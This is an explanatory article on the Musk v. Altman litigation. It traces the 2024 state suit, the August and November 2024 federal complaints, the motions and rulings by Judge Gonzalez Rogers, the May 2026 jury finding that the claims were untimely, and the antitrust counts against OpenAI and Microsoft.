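# Musk v. Altman: the federal complaint of August 2024 and the amended complaint of November 2024

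## The two federal filings, their parties and the earlier state suit

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit about what OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, owes the charity it grew out of. Elon Musk, who helped found that charity and later started a rival company, xAI, brought the case in August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. Musk alleges that Altman and Brockman raised money from him for a nonprofit laboratory and then used what it built to enrich themselves and Microsoft. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late.

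A civil case opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts and makes legal claims based on them. Each numbered claim is called a count and has its own plaintiffs, defendants and elements to prove. The allegations are not findings, and Musk makes many of his only "on information and belief", meaning that he believes they are true but doesn't know it first-hand. His lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen filed the original *Complaint* (2024), here called the August complaint, on 5 August. On 14 November they replaced it with the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), here called the November complaint. "Verified" means that Musk swore to its contents under penalty of perjury.

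### OpenAI before the lawsuits

Musk, Altman, Brockman and several others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation dedicates its property irrevocably to charitable purposes and forbids private gain. Musk and Altman co-chaired the board, and Brockman was chief technology officer.

Musk says he gave OpenAI more than $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017 and more than $44 million in total, as well as office rent, overheads and some Tesla cars. He left the board on 21 February 2018, after the founders argued over whether OpenAI should become a business and who would control it. His regular payments continued until September 2020, well after the change he objects to.

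That change came on 11 March 2019, when Altman announced OpenAI, L.P., a "capped-profit" company. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, but the new company could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed multiple of their investment, which Musk puts at 100 times. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion.

More companies followed. According to the November complaint, OpenAI, Inc. controls a managing company, OpenAI GP. OpenAI GP runs OpenAI OpCo, the renamed OpenAI, L.P., which has most of the staff and registered intellectual property. OpenAI GP also runs OpenAI Global, whose two members are Microsoft and a holding company called OAI Corporation. There is also a venture fund, the OpenAI Startup Fund, with a group of related partnerships. Both complaints treat all these companies and funds as one group, the for-profit entities.

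Musk's lawyers concede in both complaints that a charity may sometimes own a business. They call the issue "one of degree" and say that using a company to raise funds for a nonprofit causes little concern. They object that the for-profit entities took over the charity's staff and inventions. As evidence, they compare the $44,485 in revenue on OpenAI, Inc.'s 2022 tax return with the group's reported revenue a year later, which is given as "hundreds of millions" of dollars in the August complaint and $1.6 billion in the November complaint. The comparison shows that the income arose outside the nonprofit, but it does not prove that anyone moved the assets improperly or for too little.

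All three of Musk's filings involve a September 2020 contract in which OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and does better than people at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board decides when OpenAI has reached AGI, and by November 2024 it had not made that finding.

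### The state suit of February 2024

Musk first sued in the Superior Court in San Francisco, on 29 February 2024. The defendants were Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Inc. and several of its affiliates, and there were five claims:

- breach of contract
- promissory estoppel, which holds people to a promise on which someone else reasonably relied
- breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that comes with handling another's money
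- unfair business practices under California law
- an accounting, that is, a court-ordered reckoning of what became of the money

Nearly all of Musk's case depended on what he called the "Founding Agreement". He argued that Altman and Brockman had promised him a nonprofit that would develop AGI for the benefit of humanity and keep its technology open unless safety required otherwise. There was no signed contract of that name. Musk pieced the agreement together from 2015 emails, the certificate of incorporation and the founders' later conduct.

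Musk then relied on the exception for AGI in Microsoft's licence. He argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without publishing its design, was already AGI, so the licence did not cover it and OpenAI had no right to give it to Microsoft. He also argued that the board would never declare GPT-4 to be AGI, because Altman's allies had filled its seats after the directors dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, and that a judge would therefore have to decide.

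Musk's best evidence was a paper by Microsoft's own researchers, which his lawyers quote again in the August complaint. The researchers thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The phrase "yet still incomplete" weakened his case, since an incomplete AGI is hard to fit into a definition that requires outperforming people at most work.

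Musk's lawyers withdrew the state suit on 11 June 2024 without giving a reason, and no court ruled on its claims. A hearing was due the next day on OpenAI's demurrer, California's form of a motion to dismiss, which asks a judge to throw out claims that would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true. The withdrawal was "without prejudice", which left Musk free to sue again.

### The August complaint

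Eight weeks later Musk sued again, this time in federal court. The August complaint runs to 83 pages and 15 counts. Musk is the only plaintiff, and the named defendants are Altman, Brockman and 22 OpenAI entities, including OpenAI, Inc. The figure of 22 slightly overstates the size of the group, because the complaint lists OpenAI, L.P. and OpenAI OpCo separately even though Musk alleges that the first became the second in January 2023.

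The federal complaint alleges largely the same facts as the state suit but puts fraud first. Count I is promissory fraud, which means making a promise without intending to keep it, and Counts II and III are related fraud claims. Counts IV and V invoke RICO, the US racketeering statute, which lets private parties sue over a pattern of crimes such as wire fraud and claim triple damages. The contract claims start only at Count VI, and the state suit's single contract claim is now several. Musk pleads an express contract and, in case that fails, an implied-in-fact contract, which the parties' conduct can establish without a signed document. He also pleads unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep, even if there was no contract.

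Toberoff said publicly that the state suit had lacked teeth and that the new one was much more forceful. The reordering also made the missing "Founding Agreement" less of a problem, because a fraud claim can succeed without a binding agreement. Fraud claims can also lead to punitive damages. But Musk now had to prove what Altman had intended in 2015, which was a harder question of fact. The RICO and federal false advertising claims let him sue in federal court, which may also hear state-law claims that arise from the same events.

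Musk's claims were at risk of being too late from the start, because the capped-profit company dated from 2019 and his gifts had ended in 2020. Each claim was subject to a statute of limitations, a deadline for suing that runs from when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the harm. His lawyers anticipated this objection by alleging, in count after count, that the defendants had "intentionally concealed" their conduct and that Musk could not have discovered it with due diligence.

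Musk does not sue Microsoft in this filing, although he accuses it of making OpenAI dependent on its computers, forcing Altman's reinstatement and profiting from technology that should have been public. In Count XV, he nevertheless asks the court to declare Microsoft's licence void or, failing that, to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4o and their successors are AGI and therefore not covered by the licence. Courts are reluctant to cancel a contract when a party to it is not part of the case.

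### The November complaint

The amended complaint is 107 pages long and has 26 counts. Musk dropped the request for a ruling on AGI, kept the other 14 claims in some form and added 12. Eight of the new counts concern competition, three concern the duties of OpenAI, Inc.'s directors, and one is for breach of charitable trust. He also reordered the claims again, moving contract back to the front and racketeering to the end.

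The second paragraph of the amended complaint cites three alleged developments as reasons for the amendment. First, OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, which Musk's lawyers had only expected in August, was "now in full swing", with a two-year deadline and investment banks working on Microsoft's stake. Second, OpenAI and Microsoft were pressing investors not to fund competitors such as xAI. Third, OpenAI's safety practices had gone from "shambolic" to "affirmatively harmful", as researchers resigned and whole teams closed.

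Some of these allegations are newer than others. The pressure on investors dates from a funding round in October 2024, and the lawyers' source is a *Financial Times* report that relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. On safety, the lawyers can point to the departure of the policy researcher Miles Brundage in October and the closure of the team he advised. But the best-known resignations they cite, those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, date from May and were already in the August complaint.

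**xAI**, Musk's company, makes the chatbot Grok, which competes with ChatGPT. It joins him in the counts on competition, advertising and racketeering because those counts mainly allege harm to a competitor through lost investors, costlier computing power and scarcer staff. Its address, 3180 18th Street in San Francisco, is the one Musk's lawyers gave for OpenAI, Inc. in August.

**Shivon Zilis**, who has children with Musk, advised OpenAI from 2016 and served on its board from 11 March 2019 to 23 March 2023. She sues derivatively, meaning on behalf of OpenAI, Inc. for harm done to it. California law allows only members of the nonprofit to bring such claims, and only over transactions that took place at least partly while they were members. Musk's membership ended in February 2018, so he needed a co-plaintiff who was a member during OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

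Even together they leave a gap of more than a year, during which OpenAI, L.P. was legally formed, in September 2018. To cover this gap, the plaintiffs allege, on information and belief, that Altman and Brockman had agreed to find a for-profit structure by 11 February 2018, ten days before Musk resigned. A more basic doubt comes from OpenAI, Inc.'s certificate of incorporation, under which it "shall not have any members". Musk and Zilis rely on the bylaws, which give directors a member's voting rights.

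The amended complaint adds Microsoft as a defendant. Microsoft faces the competition and racketeering counts and a claim that it helped Altman and Brockman breach their duties to Musk. That claim requires actual knowledge of those duties. Musk's lawyers infer this knowledge from a director Microsoft shared with OpenAI and from the checks any company would make before investing $13.75 billion.

**Reid Hoffman and Dee Templeton.** Hoffman, a venture capitalist, served on both Microsoft's board, which he joined in 2017, and OpenAI, Inc.'s, which he left in about March 2023. Templeton, a Microsoft vice president whom the caption names as Deannah Templeton, held a non-voting seat on OpenAI, Inc.'s board from November 2023 to July 2024. Both had left that board before Musk sued them. Each faces only two counts, one for unfair competition and one for an interlocking directorate, in which the same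 person or company holds seats on the boards of two competitors.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is named as a defendant, although Musk accuses him of no wrongdoing. Count XXIII alleges self-dealing by a charity's directors, and the statute it relies on makes the attorney general a necessary party. Musk's lawyers had asked Bonta to join as a plaintiff. He had not agreed, so they used a rule that lets a plaintiff name such a person as a defendant, known as an "involuntary plaintiff". Bonta declined to take part in April 2025.

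| | State suit | August complaint | November complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 February 2024; withdrawn 11 June 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 14 November 2024 |
| Court | Superior Court, San Francisco | US District Court, Northern District of California | Same federal court |
| Plaintiffs | Musk | Musk | Musk, Zilis and xAI |
| Defendants | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Inc. and affiliates | Altman, Brockman and 22 OpenAI entities | Altman, Brockman, 21 OpenAI entities, Microsoft, Hoffman, Templeton; Bonta as involuntary plaintiff |
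| Claims | 5: contract, promissory estoppel, fiduciary duty, unfair business practices, accounting | 15: fraud, racketeering, contract, unjust enrichment, advertising and unfair competition, aiding breach of duty, interference with contract, ruling on the licence and AGI | 26: all of these except the ruling, plus antitrust, charitable trust and directors' duties |
| Remedy | Order to keep the founding promises, ruling that GPT-4 is AGI, return of money, accounting | Damages (triple under RICO), constructive trust, accounting, performance of the promises, injunction, voiding of Microsoft's licence or a ruling on AGI | Damages (triple under RICO, antitrust and advertising law), constructive trust, accounting, performance of the promises, injunction, voiding of contracts contrary to the charity's purposes |

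The November complaint adds a claim for breach of charitable trust, Count XX. A charitable trust is property given for a stated charitable purpose, which whoever holds it must use for that purpose. Musk alleges that his donations created one. In August he had already requested a constructive trust, which is a remedy by which a court treats a wrongdoer as holding property for the person wronged. He wanted the defendants to hand over to him whatever they had gained from his gifts. Count XX rests on the purpose of the gifts, so it can stand without a contract between Musk and Altman. Its weak point is whether Musk may bring it, because the attorney general ordinarily polices charities. Musk's lawyers answer that he created the trust and that, as a co-founder and early director, he has a "special interest" in OpenAI, Inc.

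Both filings belong to the same case, although its number changed from 3:24-cv-04722 to 4:24-cv-04722-YGR between them. The first digit indicates the court division, 3 for San Francisco and 4 for Oakland, and the closing letters are the initials of Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in Oakland. She had earlier presided over *Epic Games v. Apple*, an antitrust case about the App Store.

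## How the defendants answered, and how the court ruled on the promises

OpenAI moved to dismiss the August complaint in October 2024, but Musk replaced it before Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled. OpenAI and Microsoft then filed separate motions to dismiss the November complaint. She decided those motions in stages during 2025. OpenAI (2025) set out its defence most fully on 17 October 2025 in a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide claims without a trial because the evidence could not support them. By then the two sides had exchanged documents and questioned each other's witnesses under oath.

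### The defence

OpenAI's lawyers first pointed out that nobody had signed a founding agreement. They wrote that when they pressed Musk under oath to substantiate one, he offered "no facts, only evasion". Eight days before they filed the motion, Musk had given up his last contract claim, after the judge told him to choose between it and his claim for unjust enrichment.

The defendants also relied on what Musk had wanted. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Gonzalez Rogers summarised the evidence on the talks that followed in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever seemed to prefer adding a business to the charity, while Musk wanted to join OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". In 2024 OpenAI had published emails on its website to show that Musk sought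 majority ownership and control of a for-profit OpenAI. Early in 2018, the other founders rejected his proposal to take direct control. This evidence weakens Musk's portrayal of himself as a donor who would never have accepted a business. But it doesn't show that he agreed to a business run by other people, and the judge noted that he insisted throughout the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

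Musk knew about the capped-profit company in March 2019 but did not sue until 2024, after he had started a competitor. OpenAI's lawyers called him "a frustrated commercial competitor seeking to slow down a mission-driven market leader", and OpenAI filed counterclaims against him. That motive could explain why he waited, but it does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise, because a competitor can still have a good claim.

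Microsoft's own defence was that it knew of no conditions on Musk's gifts. In its 2019, 2021 and 2023 agreements, OpenAI had promised Microsoft that the deals would breach no obligation to anyone else. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk either. But Musk's lawyers had a March 2018 email about OpenAI's commercial plans in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Scott was guessing at what donors would think, which does not show that he knew about a promise. Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless refused to end the case against Microsoft before trial, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

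### Was there a binding promise or trust?

Gonzalez Rogers first took up this question when Musk asked her to block OpenAI's conversion until the trial. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must normally show that he is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm no later remedy could repair. She denied Musk's request on 4 March 2025 in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

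Musk's lawyers had given the judge emails from 2015 to 2017 and some of his later posts on X. She wrote that, apart from the emails, there was no contract or gift document with terms and conditions. She found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had used their commitments to solicit money. But one of the exhibits to Musk's complaint implied that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chance of proving a trust "a toss-up", which was too low for an injunction.

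Other parts of her reasoning favoured Musk. If a trust existed, she wrote, the public would benefit from an injunction, and using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a business would cause irreparable harm. She offered him an early trial on the trust claim. But she also observed that his offer in February 2025 to buy all of OpenAI's assets for $97.375 billion undermined his claim of irreparable harm. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

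Musk faced an easier test on the motions to dismiss, because the judge had to assume his allegations were true. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) ruled on 1 May that emails written over four years did not form an express contract. She let the implied-in-fact contract and fraud claims go forward, finding that Musk had adequately alleged that the defendants promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit to get his money, while intending to build a business that would enrich them.

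Several other claims failed because of what Musk's lawyers had written in the complaint. They had described the for-profit entities as alter egos of OpenAI, Inc., and under California law an agent can't interfere with its principal's contract or help its principal commit a wrong, so three counts against those entities failed. The false advertising claim failed because Musk had helped write the December 2015 statements that supposedly misled him.

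The judge dismissed the count accusing Microsoft of aiding fraud but allowed the count of aiding a breach of duty to proceed. The alleged false promises were made from 2015 to early 2019, and Microsoft did nothing to assist a for-profit transition until July 2019, so it could not have helped anyone make them. But a breach of trust could continue after that date, and the judge found it plausible that Microsoft knew of the trust and substantially helped violate it.

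Twelve former OpenAI employees had asked in April to file a brief. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and one of them called Altman "a person of low integrity". Gonzalez Rogers denied the request because the brief consisted of factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. In deciding the motion to dismiss, she was already taking Musk's factual allegations as true, so more facts on his side could not have changed the result.

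In October, OpenAI's lawyers made the more technical argument that every gift to a charity comes with the limits in the charity's charter, and that a gift for the charity's general purposes creates no separate trust the donor can enforce. Musk would have needed restrictions specific to his own gifts. The restrictions his lawyers identified matched OpenAI's public commitments, and OpenAI's tax filings, which Musk could access, reported no restricted donations.

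On fraud, the defendants argued that Altman's 2017 message saying he was "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit structure expressed a feeling rather than a fact. They added that Musk could not have relied on it, because he had stopped his large quarterly gifts the month before. That argument was incomplete, because Musk still paid just under $10 million towards OpenAI's rent after he left the board in 2018.

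Musk's evidence had also improved, chiefly through Brockman's private notes. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over control, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) He added that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk.

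The notes are evidence of whether Brockman meant what he told Musk, which is usually the hardest part of a fraud case to prove. They are weaker evidence of a trust, because a trust depends on the terms on which Musk gave the money, and Brockman was writing to himself. In some of the notes, he also seems to be talking himself out of a plan.

On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's motion on all four remaining claims: charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. (Constructive fraud means gaining an advantage by misleading someone to whom one owes a duty, even without intending to deceive.) According to Bloomberg Government, she considered the evidence of a trust unclear, which is a reason to hold a trial. She ended two claims against Microsoft, interference with contract and unjust enrichment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against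 OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) explained that Musk could still seek restitution from Microsoft as a remedy if he proved that it had aided a breach.

### Who may sue on a charity's behalf

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the self-dealing count that Musk and Zilis had brought in the charity's name. She held that past membership of OpenAI, Inc. was not enough to sue under the self-dealing statute, and neither of them was a current member, director or officer. In May she dismissed the other two derivative counts for the same reason, so she did not have to decide whether OpenAI, Inc. had members.

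The statute also lets the attorney general authorise someone else to sue, a position known as relator status. Musk and Zilis applied for it, and Bonta refused in April 2025. The refusal left Musk without a public authority's backing for a claim that public authorities usually bring, but it was not a finding that OpenAI had behaved properly.

The remaining question was whether Musk had standing as a settlor, the person who creates a trust. In March Gonzalez Rogers accepted that he did, citing a "modern trend". The third edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, reflects that trend by listing settlors among those who may enforce a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no California court had adopted that rule, and that California requires a donor to have kept some right to get the property back. Musk had disclaimed any such right.

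In a 2005 case, a court let a donor sue over a chair in heart surgery that it had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles. Gonzalez Rogers read the decision to mean that the attorney general's power to police charities does not prevent donors from suing. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the donor's contract would have sent the money to another medical school if the university broke the terms, whereas Musk had no such contract.

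They also argued that Musk was not the donor. He had sent his cash first to YC.org, which acted as OpenAI's sponsor until OpenAI obtained its tax exemption, and later to donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund takes ownership of the money. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction and can recommend where the money goes, but the fund decides. They said YC.org and the funds had made the gifts to OpenAI, and Musk had given up his legal interest in exchange for the deduction. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, had held that a donor could not sue such a fund for mismanaging his contributions.

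Gonzalez Rogers noted that neither side had identified a case in which an intermediary failed to pass on Musk's money as directed, and she let the trust claim proceed. She put his donations at about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office space, while the November complaint had claimed more than $44 million. Her figure is a little over a quarter of the roughly $133 million in contributions that OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020.

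### When did Musk know?

The trust and fraud claims had a three-year time limit. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so these claims were too late if he knew, or should have known, of the harm before 5 August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the limit for unjust enrichment was two years, with a cut-off of 5 August 2022, unless the claim was based on fraud.

Musk first pleaded the trust claim in November 2024, but an amended claim about the same events ordinarily keeps the original filing date. That rule does not ordinarily apply to a new defendant such as Microsoft, so a three-year limit on the claim against it is counted back from 14 November 2024, which gives a cut-off of 14 November 2021.

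Much of the story falls before all of these dates:

- **September 2017:** Musk receives the assurances that he later calls fraudulent.
- **31 August 2018:** Altman sends him draft terms for OpenAI, L.P., and Musk does not reply.
- **March 2019:** Altman sends him a draft announcement of the new company. On the day it becomes public, Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has "no financial interest in the for-profit arm".
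- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- **September 2020:** Musk makes his last payment on the 14th. Later that month he writes publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".
- **March 2021:** Microsoft invests a further $2 billion.

Musk's claims could be timely only if they rested on later events. In February 2022, Altman discussed with Microsoft a plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. Musk's lawyers argued that the 2023 deal breached the trust by eliminating the earlier capped-profit structure, according to the Daily Journal.

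Musk also had a reasonable argument that he knew less in 2019 than the emails suggest. Altman's draft announcement said investors should never expect a profit. The actual cap on returns was above $250 billion, with anything beyond it going to the nonprofit, and OpenAI moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and all its employees into the new company. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how large the cap was or about the transfer.

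These uncertainties prolonged the case. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers declined to find the fraud claim time-barred, because Altman's 2019 email was about the new company, while Musk's claim was about promises concerning OpenAI, Inc. In January 2026 she again left the dates to be decided at trial.

But what a plaintiff *should* have known also counts legally. A person who learns enough to become suspicious has to investigate, and Musk's own best evidence showed that he was suspicious. In September 2017 he emailed his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their startup. His lawyers needed that email to show that he had set a condition, but OpenAI's lawyers could use it to show that he had seen the danger seven years before he sued. His 2020 remark about Microsoft was even harder to explain away, because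 it concerned the partnership he later sued over and he made it more than ten months before the earliest cut-off.

### From 26 counts to the verdict

Musk and xAI filed a Second Amended Complaint on 22 May 2025, without Zilis, in which they tried to repair the racketeering claims. Gonzalez Rogers had found that creating subsidiaries and developing technology were not racketeering crimes, and that Musk's lawyers had combined his lost donations with competitive harm to xAI, a separate company. She dismissed the new version in August, this time for good.

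Musk dropped his fraud claims, although they had survived every motion. On 24 April 2026, the Friday before jury selection, the judge granted his request to "streamline" the case (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). He no longer had to prove what Altman and Brockman had privately intended, but he gave up the claims that opened his August complaint. The charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims remained against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, as did the claim against Microsoft for aiding a breach of duty.

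The table follows the numbering of the November complaint and leaves out the competition claims and the related federal advertising claim.

| Count | Claim | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Express contract | Judge dismissed it, May 2025 |
| II | Implied-in-fact contract | Judge allowed it, May 2025; Musk dropped it, October 2025 |
| III | Good faith and fair dealing, the implied duty not to deprive the other side of a contract's benefits | Judge dismissed it as a duplicate of Count II, May 2025 |
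| IV | Unjust enrichment | Against Microsoft: judge ended it as a separate claim, January 2026. Against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: too late, May 2026 |
| V | Interference with contract | Judge dismissed it against the for-profit entities, May 2025, and ruled for Microsoft, January 2026 |
| VI, VII | Constructive fraud and fraud | Judge allowed both, May 2025 and January 2026; Musk dropped them, April 2026 |
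| VIII | Aiding fraud | Judge dismissed it against all defendants, May 2025 |
| XIX | False advertising under California law | Judge dismissed it, May 2025 |
| XX | Breach of charitable trust | Too late, May 2026 |
| XXI | Aiding breach of duty to Musk | Judge dismissed it against the for-profit entities, May 2025. Against Microsoft: too late, May 2026 |
| XXII, XXIV | Breach of duty to OpenAI, Inc., and aiding it | Judge dismissed both because Musk and Zilis could not sue for the charity, May 2025 |
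| XXIII | Self-dealing | Judge dismissed it for the same reason, March 2025 |
| XXV, XXVI | Racketeering and conspiracy | Judge dismissed both, May 2025, and again after amendment, August 2025 |

The nine jurors had an advisory role, so the judge had the final decision. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, they took about two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late, including on the claim against Microsoft. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reported that the jurors found Musk had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021.

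Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters the jury had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts". His description goes further than the verdict, because the jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken a trust.

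Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal and that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. The question of when Musk knew enough to sue is largely factual, and the Ninth Circuit overturns a trial judge's factual findings only when they are clearly wrong.

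## The claim that OpenAI and Microsoft suppressed competition

In the *Verified First Amended Complaint*, Musk and xAI added the allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft had unlawfully shut out their rivals (Counts IX to XVI). The jury's verdict in May 2026 did not cover these counts, which depend much less on what Altman promised in 2015. Musk and xAI have to show that the two companies harmed competition in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code on request, and that the loss of competition injured xAI. If they win, they can claim triple damages.

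The counts rest on two federal statutes, the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act, and two California ones.

| Count | Law | What it forbids | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IX | Sherman Act, section 1 | Agreements between separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade | OpenAI and Microsoft made investors agree not to fund rivals |
| X | Sherman Act, section 2 | Monopolising a market, or attempting or conspiring to | The two companies together dominate generative AI |
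| XI | Cartwright Act (California), section 16720 | Combinations to restrict trade, limit output or fix prices | As in Count IX |
| XII | Unfair Practices Act (California) | Selling below cost in order to injure competitors | Microsoft sold computing, and both companies sold AI products, at a loss |
| XIII | Clayton Act, section 3 | Selling goods on condition that the buyer avoids the seller's competitors, where this may substantially lessen competition | Exclusive computing and licensing deals |
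| XIV | Cartwright Act (California), section 16727 | Much the same as Clayton Act, section 3 | As in Count XIII |
| XV | Clayton Act, section 7 | Acquiring a company's shares or assets where this may substantially lessen competition | Microsoft acquired a stake in OpenAI and rights to its technology |
| XVI | Clayton Act, section 8 | Serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size | Hoffman and Templeton linked the two boards |

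### The alleged conduct

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors in October 2024. Musk's lawyers allege that Altman, urged on by the other defendants, let investors take part only if they agreed not to invest in competitors, and that he singled out xAI. The *Financial Times* article they quote makes a weaker claim, that OpenAI had "asked" investors to avoid rivals such as Anthropic and xAI and expected exclusivity. One unnamed person recalled OpenAI telling investors, "you can't commit to our competitors". Investors wanted more shares than OpenAI was selling, which gave the company the power to make such a demand.

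The plaintiffs call this a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts without examining their effects, but only if competitors have agreed with one another. Separate deals between OpenAI and its investors would not be enough. Musk and xAI needed evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on the boycott as rivals, or that the investors had agreed among themselves.

The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had to buy its computing only from Microsoft, and that Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. But by their own figures, Microsoft had about 24% of the worldwide computing market at the end of 2023, behind Amazon's 31%, so other companies provided most of the supply. In addition, the two statutes on exclusive dealing apply only to goods, and computing power rented over the internet looks more like a service.

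The lawyers cite how little OpenAI paid Microsoft as evidence that Microsoft sold it computing below cost. They allege that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on computing in 2017 but less than $230,000 on all Microsoft products and services in the two and a half years after Microsoft's 2019 investment. Those numbers would also make sense if Microsoft had supplied the computing as part of its investment.

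On chatbots, the lawyers cite a projected OpenAI loss of $5 billion in 2024. They also find it suspicious that ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Copilot Pro both cost $20 a month and that Google then charged $19.99. But young companies often lose money while they grow, and a rival may match a price without any agreement. Under federal law, a plaintiff who complains of low prices must normally show that the seller could later recover its losses by charging more. California's Unfair Practices Act does not require this, but the seller must have intended to injure competitors.

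The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI was on track to spend $1.5 billion on 1,500 employees, about $1 million each, in an attempt to starve competitors of talent. They further allege that OpenAI and Microsoft exchanged customer lists, prices and research.

The broadest allegation is that OpenAI and Microsoft carried out a "de facto merger", combining in practice without a formal takeover. "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft," Musk's lawyers write. Their evidence includes shared office space in San Francisco, staff moving between the companies, and a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, during the 2023 board crisis: "We are below them, above them, around them."

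This theory conflicts with some of the other counts. Section 1 requires two separate parties, because a company can't conspire with itself, and the ban on shared directors applies only to competitors. The lawyers support those counts with Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2024, which listed OpenAI as a competitor for the first time. A plaintiff may plead inconsistent theories, but Musk and xAI could not win on all of them.

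### The 69% market share

The plaintiffs define the market as "generative AI models and platforms" worldwide, except in countries such as China that heavily restrict internet access. The definition covers both chatbots for the public and models that programmers build into their own software. Someone who wants one may have little use for the other, so OpenAI and Microsoft could argue that the two belong to different markets.

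Musk's lawyers say that OpenAI and Microsoft together held about 69% of this market at the end of 2023, and that the next largest competitor, Amazon Web Services, held 8%. They do not say whether these are shares of revenue, users or something else. Shares of chatbot users seem unlikely, because the lawyers name eight leading products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and none of them is Amazon's. Amazon's second place would make more sense if the figures measured business spending on models and platforms, but then they would be weak evidence of Grok's position among chatbots.

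Combining the two companies' market shares matters most for the monopoly claim. The Ninth Circuit has treated a 65% share as initial evidence of monopoly power, but one company must normally hold that share. With a joint share of 69%, either company could have reached 65% only if the other had 4% or less. Because the plaintiffs give no separate figures, they have to prove that OpenAI and Microsoft acted as a single business or conspired to monopolise the market together.

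A large market share also matters less if newcomers can enter easily. Musk's lawyers argue that they can't, because training a model is expensive and each new user makes an established product more useful and easier to improve. They note that ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and that Inflection, a chatbot company Hoffman co-founded, gave up competing in March 2024. xAI is a counterexample, since Musk founded it in March 2023 and it raised more than $11 billion within two years.

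xAI says it was nevertheless harmed: some investors turned it down because of OpenAI's terms, it could not license OpenAI's technology, and it had to build its own computing facilities because Microsoft would not offer it terms close to OpenAI's. It also complains of difficulty hiring scientists. Some of this could be the ordinary result of competing with a richer company. Antitrust law compensates a business only for harm that comes from reduced competition, so xAI would have to separate the two.

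### Hoffman, Templeton and the shared board seats

According to Gonzalez Rogers, Hoffman served on both boards from March 2018 to March 2023. Templeton held a non-voting seat from about 29 November 2023 until 9 July 2024.

The two counts against them, XVI and XVII, concern only this board service. The plaintiffs do not allege that either defendant set prices, negotiated the licence or pressed investors for exclusivity. Count XVII, for unfair competition, covers the same board service because California's law lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other laws. Musk's lawyers use that rule very broadly, even including the alleged copying of 209,707 *New York Times* works.

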